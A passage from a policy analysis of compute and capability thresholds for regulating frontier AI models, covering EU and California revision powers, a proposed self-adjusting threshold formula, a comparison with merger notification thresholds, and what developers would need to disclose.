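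The main difficulty is deciding what caused the speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited the first change to AI doing research, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. The second could be the result of Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. METR's team saw internal evidence that points to AI as a major cause, but most of it is redacted, so outsiders can't rule out reinforcement learning as the explanation.

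A company could also game the measure by choosing a fast period as its baseline, which makes the present look slower.

Lifland and colleagues suggest a rule that doesn't require measuring acceleration. A company could use a model for AI research only after some time, perhaps nine months, had passed since the model finished training. In early December 2026, that would allow Anthropic to use Claude Opus 4.6, announced in February, but not Mythos Preview or anything newer. An auditor would need only dates and usage logs. A company could evade the rule by continuing to train an old model under its old name, so further training would have to restart the waiting period. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has floated a much shorter wait of some days before a company uses a new internal model for capabilities research.

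Either rule would affect hardly anyone outside the leading laboratories. It could burden those laboratories more than anything else on this list, because it takes away their best research tool.

### The candidates compared

| Measure | Known before training ends | Hard to game | Checkable by outsiders | Resistant to algorithmic gains | Light on harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line at 10^25 | Yes | Partly | Partly, from chip records | No | Only with a size test |
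| A tenth of the largest run | Yes, if the largest run is known | Partly | Poorly | No | Fairly |
| Developer's revenue or research spending | Yes | Revenue yes, spending partly | Yes, with audits | Yes | No |
| Pretraining loss | Before reinforcement learning | No | Only with deep access | In pretraining only | Partly |
| Capability index | No | Partly | Yes for released models | Yes | Partly |
| Direct tests | No | Partly | With access | Yes | Yes |
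| Speed-up of AI research | Yes, from existing models | No | Poorly | Yes | Yes |
| Cheap filter, then a direct test | Filter yes, verdict no | Partly | Partly | Only if the filter is | Yes |

The measures that best indicate danger come late, while regulators have only weak indicators early on. This is the argument for using an easily applied filter to decide which models get a direct test. To see what this gains and loses, suppose the invented filter from earlier, which covered 9 of 10 dangerous models and 50 of 1,000 harmless ones, is followed by a test that recognises 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones.

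| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models restricted | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 9 of 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Test alone, for every model | 9 of 10 | 100 | 1,010 |
| Filter, then test | About 8 of 10 | 5 | 59 |

The combination restricts a tenth as many harmless models as the filter alone and needs about a seventeenth of the tests, which makes strict duties practical. But it catches fewer dangerous models than either rule alone, because it misses any model that either stage misses. It is also no harder to game, since a developer needs to fool only one of the two stages.

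If the filter is a fixed compute line, the combination of filter and test will drift as that line does. The remedy is to widen the filter, for example by testing any model whose compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP or whose developer spends more than a set amount on research. If each condition separately catches 9 of 10 dangerous models and their errors are unrelated, together they miss only 1 in 100, but they also send roughly 98 harmless models to be tested instead of 50. Most of those would pass the test, so the extra cost is mainly the testing, and the developers who pay it are either large or already spending millions of dollars on a single model.

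## Keeping a threshold current

Every measure compared so far will eventually need updating, and how quickly that happens depends on who has the power to update it. Nobody has lowered any of the legal compute thresholds since October 2023. The compute needed for a given capability has fallen about fourfold in that time, according to the slowest of the main estimates.

### Europe's two powers

Article 51 of the AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that the Commission adopts itself but must first discuss with experts from the member states. The new threshold becomes law if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

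The Commission had not used this power by July 2026, when its consolidated text still set the threshold at 10^25, even though experts and governments had been urging an update since at least April. A change would take about nine months if drafting took six and nobody objected. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 2.2 if it halves every 8 months, or 5.6 if it falls tenfold a year. That delay is tolerable, so the procedure isn't the main reason the threshold is out of date.

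The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's independent scientific panel. Parliament and the Council can't veto a designation. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months. No such designation is publicly known. The power suits one alarming model better than dozens of moderately worrying ones, because the Commission has to make a separate case for each. It also has to find out about the model, and developers don't have to notify it of models below the threshold.

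### The power California dropped

California's legislators twice planned to let an agency change the definition of a covered model. LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session* summarises a version of SB 1047 that would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the definition by January 2027 and every year after, with the approval of a new board.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the threshold of 10^26 operations would have applied only until the Attorney General replaced it. The Attorney General could have done so by 1 January 2027 and updated the definition yearly after that. The new definition would have had to be as simple as possible, let developers know early whether it covered them, and be verifiable by outsiders.

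If the Attorney General found that poorly funded developers, or developers well behind the frontier, could create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could only send the legislature a proposal. The Attorney General could therefore have lowered the threshold to keep Anthropic and OpenAI above it, but could not have extended the law to a small laboratory that copied their models cheaply.

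By September the bill no longer included the power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of the amended bill, lists this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Two industry groups opposed the bill, and three more said they would oppose it unless it was amended. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. There was also a reasonable argument for removing the power, whether or not anyone made it, because the Attorney General would have both decided which companies the law covered and sued the ones that broke it.

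The same round of amendments removed models below the compute threshold from the law. Under the July draft, a company that had trained one model with more than 10^26 operations had duties for all its foundation models, so the draft would have covered most of the Claude models of 2026 without a change to the threshold.

Instead of the Attorney General's power, SB 53 has a yearly review in which the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The entry for this review in California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the first deadline and showed no filing as of August 2026.

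The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to pass a new law. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that California bills usually take effect the following January. A faster change needs a two-thirds vote, a budget bill, an executive order or emergency powers. On the ordinary route, a change recommended on 1 January 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028. The Attorney General could have put a new threshold into force a year earlier.

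### Orders and policies that change overnight

Executive Order 14110 also told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that kept the threshold at 10^26, but it never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the order, and the threshold with it, less than 15 months after President Biden signed it.

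An executive can also tighten rules quickly. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported on 18 September that the governor had revived parts of the bill he once vetoed, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models. The recommendations he ordered came out two months later. But a governor can't rewrite a statute by order, so SB 53's definitions didn't change.

Companies revise their own policies fastest. Anthropic, for example, narrowed a security standard eight days before having to meet it. If a large developer materially changes its framework, SB 53 now requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't stop the developer from loosening the framework.

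Of the signed AI threshold laws that have not been repealed, only New York's RAISE Act has been substantially changed. New York amended it about three months after Governor Hochul signed it, so a legislature can evidently act quickly when the governor and the sponsors agree.

| Route | Time for a change | Used so far? | Fall in compute needed meanwhile (8-month halving / tenfold a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
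| EU delegated act | About 9 months, if drafting takes 6 | No | 2.2× / 5.6× |
| EU designation of one model | No fixed period | None publicly known | Depends on the case |
| SB 53 review, then a new law | About 12 months after the report | First report due January 2027 | 2.8× / 10× |
| New York amendment | About 3 months | Yes, mostly to narrow the law | 1.3× / 1.8× |
| US executive order | One day to revoke | Yes, revoked | None |
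| Company policy | Days | Yes, often | Almost none |

The table understates the delay in California because it measures it only from the report's arrival. Newsom signed the law in September 2025, 27 months before January 2028. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about tenfold at the slower rate and almost 180-fold at the faster one.

### California's proposals of November 2026

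According to the Governor of California's summary, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The state would also be able to order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

According to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost, developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. They would also have to report more kinds of incident and disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies, which now choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate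 hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

The proposal that matters most for thresholds would change who counts as a large developer. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, agreed with the panel that heavy investment in AI research should be enough to qualify a company, whatever its revenue. This would cover a laboratory that has raised billions but sold nothing. It would not by itself extend the law to models below 10^26 operations, because most of SB 53's duties also depend on the compute test, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out soon after the law passed.

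A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, goes further on both points. Its tests of a company's size include spending more than $500 million a year on AI research and development, and raising more than $1 billion for AI. It also sets a 10^26 threshold and would let a commission adjust it by regulation, a power much like the one the legislature removed from SB 53.

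In the Carnegie Endowment's November report on SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues treat coverage as one of the first choices California has to get right, because it will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. They warn that responding too early may entrench a rule that doesn't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. They generally advise using the law to produce evidence and then revising it. That is sensible if revision is quick, which it currently isn't in California.

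Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly, starting in January, on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. Moses notes that the federal government would probably resist any binding requirement, since a Justice Department task force is already targeting California's AI laws.

### A revision rule with numbers

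A statute could avoid much of this delay by containing a formula in place of a number. One simple version sets the threshold at a third of the least compute known to have produced a model with a declared dangerous capability. The regulator recalculates it every six months, and no single step may more than halve or double it:

target = M ÷ 3

new threshold = target, limited to between half and twice the old threshold

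M is the least compute used so far for a dangerous model. Dividing M by 3 gives the regulator some warning. If the compute needed for the capability halves every 8 months, it takes almost 13 months to fall to a third of M. If it falls tenfold a year, it takes less than 6 months, so the margin would run out just before the next recalculation.

The example below starts from a threshold of 10^26. The first row uses Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, and the other values of M are invented.

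| Recalculated | M | Target | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| January 2026 | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| July 2026 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| January 2027 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^24 | 7.3 × 10^24 |

The limit on each step protects developers from sudden changes, but here it also causes a miss. In January 2026 the target is 2 × 10^25, but the threshold can only fall to 2.5 × 10^25, so the dangerous model that appears that spring, at 2.2 × 10^25, is below it. Halving twice a year allows a fourfold fall each year, which is enough for the 8-month rate but not for a tenfold yearly fall. To match the tenfold rate, each step would have to allow a factor of about 3.2.

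The input is uncertain even in the first row. Epoch's range for Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the target could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 6.7 × 10^25. Anthropic also activated its safeguards for Opus 4 only as a precaution, and the statute would have to specify whether that counts as a declaration. If it doesn't, the rule may have had no qualifying declaration in 2025, because OpenAI's first declarations were precautionary too.

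The rule also gives developers a reason not to test carefully, because a company that finds a dangerous capability in an unusually efficient model lowers the threshold for everyone, including its own smaller models. An outside evaluator should therefore make the declaration, or at least be able to.

### More and more harmless models

A threshold that tracks the least compute needed to train a dangerous model will also cover many models that aren't dangerous, because developers differ by up to 61-fold in efficiency. If the most efficient developer can build a dangerous model with 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the least efficient might need 1.3 × 10^27. The formula would cover the least efficient developer's models from 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/180 of the compute that developer might need to build a dangerous one.

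In Kumar and Manning's forecast, each tenfold range of compute near the top contains about 15 new models a year. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 7.3 × 10^24 would therefore add about 17 models a year. Suppose the regulator reviewed 10 models a year under the old threshold, 4 of them dangerous, and only 2 of the 17 added models are dangerous. The share of its reviews that covered dangerous models would fall from 40 percent to 22 percent, while its workload would almost triple.

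No setting of the formula avoids this. If M is divided by a smaller number, the threshold covers fewer harmless models but gives less warning. A floor, such as 10^24 FLOP, would protect universities and small start-ups, but eventually a dangerous model would fall below it. The most practical response is again a light first duty followed by a direct test. The threshold can then fall quite far before it does much harm, provided someone pays for the tests.

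### How merger thresholds update themselves

US competition law includes a threshold that adjusts automatically. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the government before large mergers. Congress set the basic threshold at $15 million and left it there for 24 years. Prices roughly tripled in that time, so more and more ordinary deals had to be reported. In 2000 Congress raised the threshold to $50 million and ordered yearly adjustments in line with gross national product, starting in 2005. The Federal Trade Commission publishes the new figure each January. The 2026 threshold is $133.9 million, a rise of about 4.6 percent a year.

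Nobody has to lobby for the increase or vote on it, and lawyers can predict it fairly well. The formula also lowers the threshold when the economy shrinks, as it did in 2010, from $65.2 million to $63.4 million, and in 2021, from $94 million to $92 million.

AI thresholds are harder to index than the merger threshold. Government statisticians measure national product, and no merging company can noticeably change it. Algorithmic efficiency has no comparable measure. The main estimates of its yearly growth range from 1.57-fold to 60-fold, and much of the underlying data belongs to the companies that the threshold would cover. The merger threshold also usually rises, which spares companies paperwork, so they have little reason to fight it. An AI threshold that kept up with algorithmic progress would fall, and the developers newly covered by each cut would have reason to object.

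The merger threshold decides only who must notify the government. The agencies can still investigate and challenge a deal below it, just as the European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP.

### Formula or discretion

People who favour a fixed formula want developers to know the rules before they spend money on a training run. They also expect a regulator to act late, or not at all, when every change is politically contested. Europe's experience supports the second point, because the Commission has had the power to amend its threshold for more than two years and hasn't changed it.

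The case for discretion is that a formula tracks only what its drafters anticipated. The rule above would have kept counting training operations while developers moved to reasoning and tools. It would also have used a doubtful estimate for Opus 4 as if it were certain. A regulator could have discounted the estimate, counted reinforcement learning differently, or switched to measuring research spending. The July draft of SB 53 was a reasonable compromise because it let the Attorney General choose the measure but specified the qualities the measure needed.

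Many safety advocates worry that any power to revise thresholds will be used to loosen them, and past revisions justify the worry. Trump's revocation removed a threshold, New York's amendments narrowed coverage, and Anthropic raised its AI research threshold four months before declaring that it had met the threshold. Each change had a defensible reason. But the few companies that benefit from looser rules are rich and watch these thresholds closely, while most people who benefit from tighter rules don't know the thresholds exist.

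A ratchet would help, letting the threshold fall automatically but rise only by a vote of the legislature. If a mistaken estimate pushed the threshold too low, the error would be hard to undo, but an exception for correcting factual errors, with the evidence published, should cover most such cases. As long as the duties stay light, the worst result of an unnecessary fall is some wasted testing. On balance, an automatic fall combined with a power to designate individual models looks better than relying only on a formula or only on discretion.

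### What developers would have to disclose

None of these rules can work with the information developers publish now. SB 53 requires developers to publish basic facts about each new model, but training compute isn't one of them. The Department of Technology therefore has to advise on a compute threshold even though this requirement doesn't entitle it to know how much compute the models used.

The state's incident data won't show legislators whether the models involved were above or below a proposed threshold. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, but the summary will be anonymised and aggregated, so legislators won't be able to match an incident to a model. The November proposal on computing used to automate AI development would help with recursive self-improvement, but it concerns a different figure.

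To run the formula, a regulator would need the following for every capable model, including internal ones:

- total training compute, with separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and the number format used
- any older model that the developer trained further or used as a teacher
- the date on which the running total passed the threshold
- the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, including the ones that found nothing
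- the exact model involved in each incident

The negative results matter as much as the alarming ones, because without them nobody can count false alarms. The list also has to include models some way below the current threshold, or the regulator would never see the dangerous ones that should lead it to lower the threshold.

Most of this could stay confidential. The EU already receives compute estimates from developers above its threshold, and accepts an error of 30 percent, which is precise enough for a formula that divides by 3. The threshold has to be public, though. If the regulator announces 5 × 10^25, anyone can multiply by 3 to learn the training compute of the dangerous model that used the least, and competitors could probably guess whose it was. Rounding the threshold to the nearest of a few preset steps, such as 10^25, 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25, would hide the exact figure with little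 downside.
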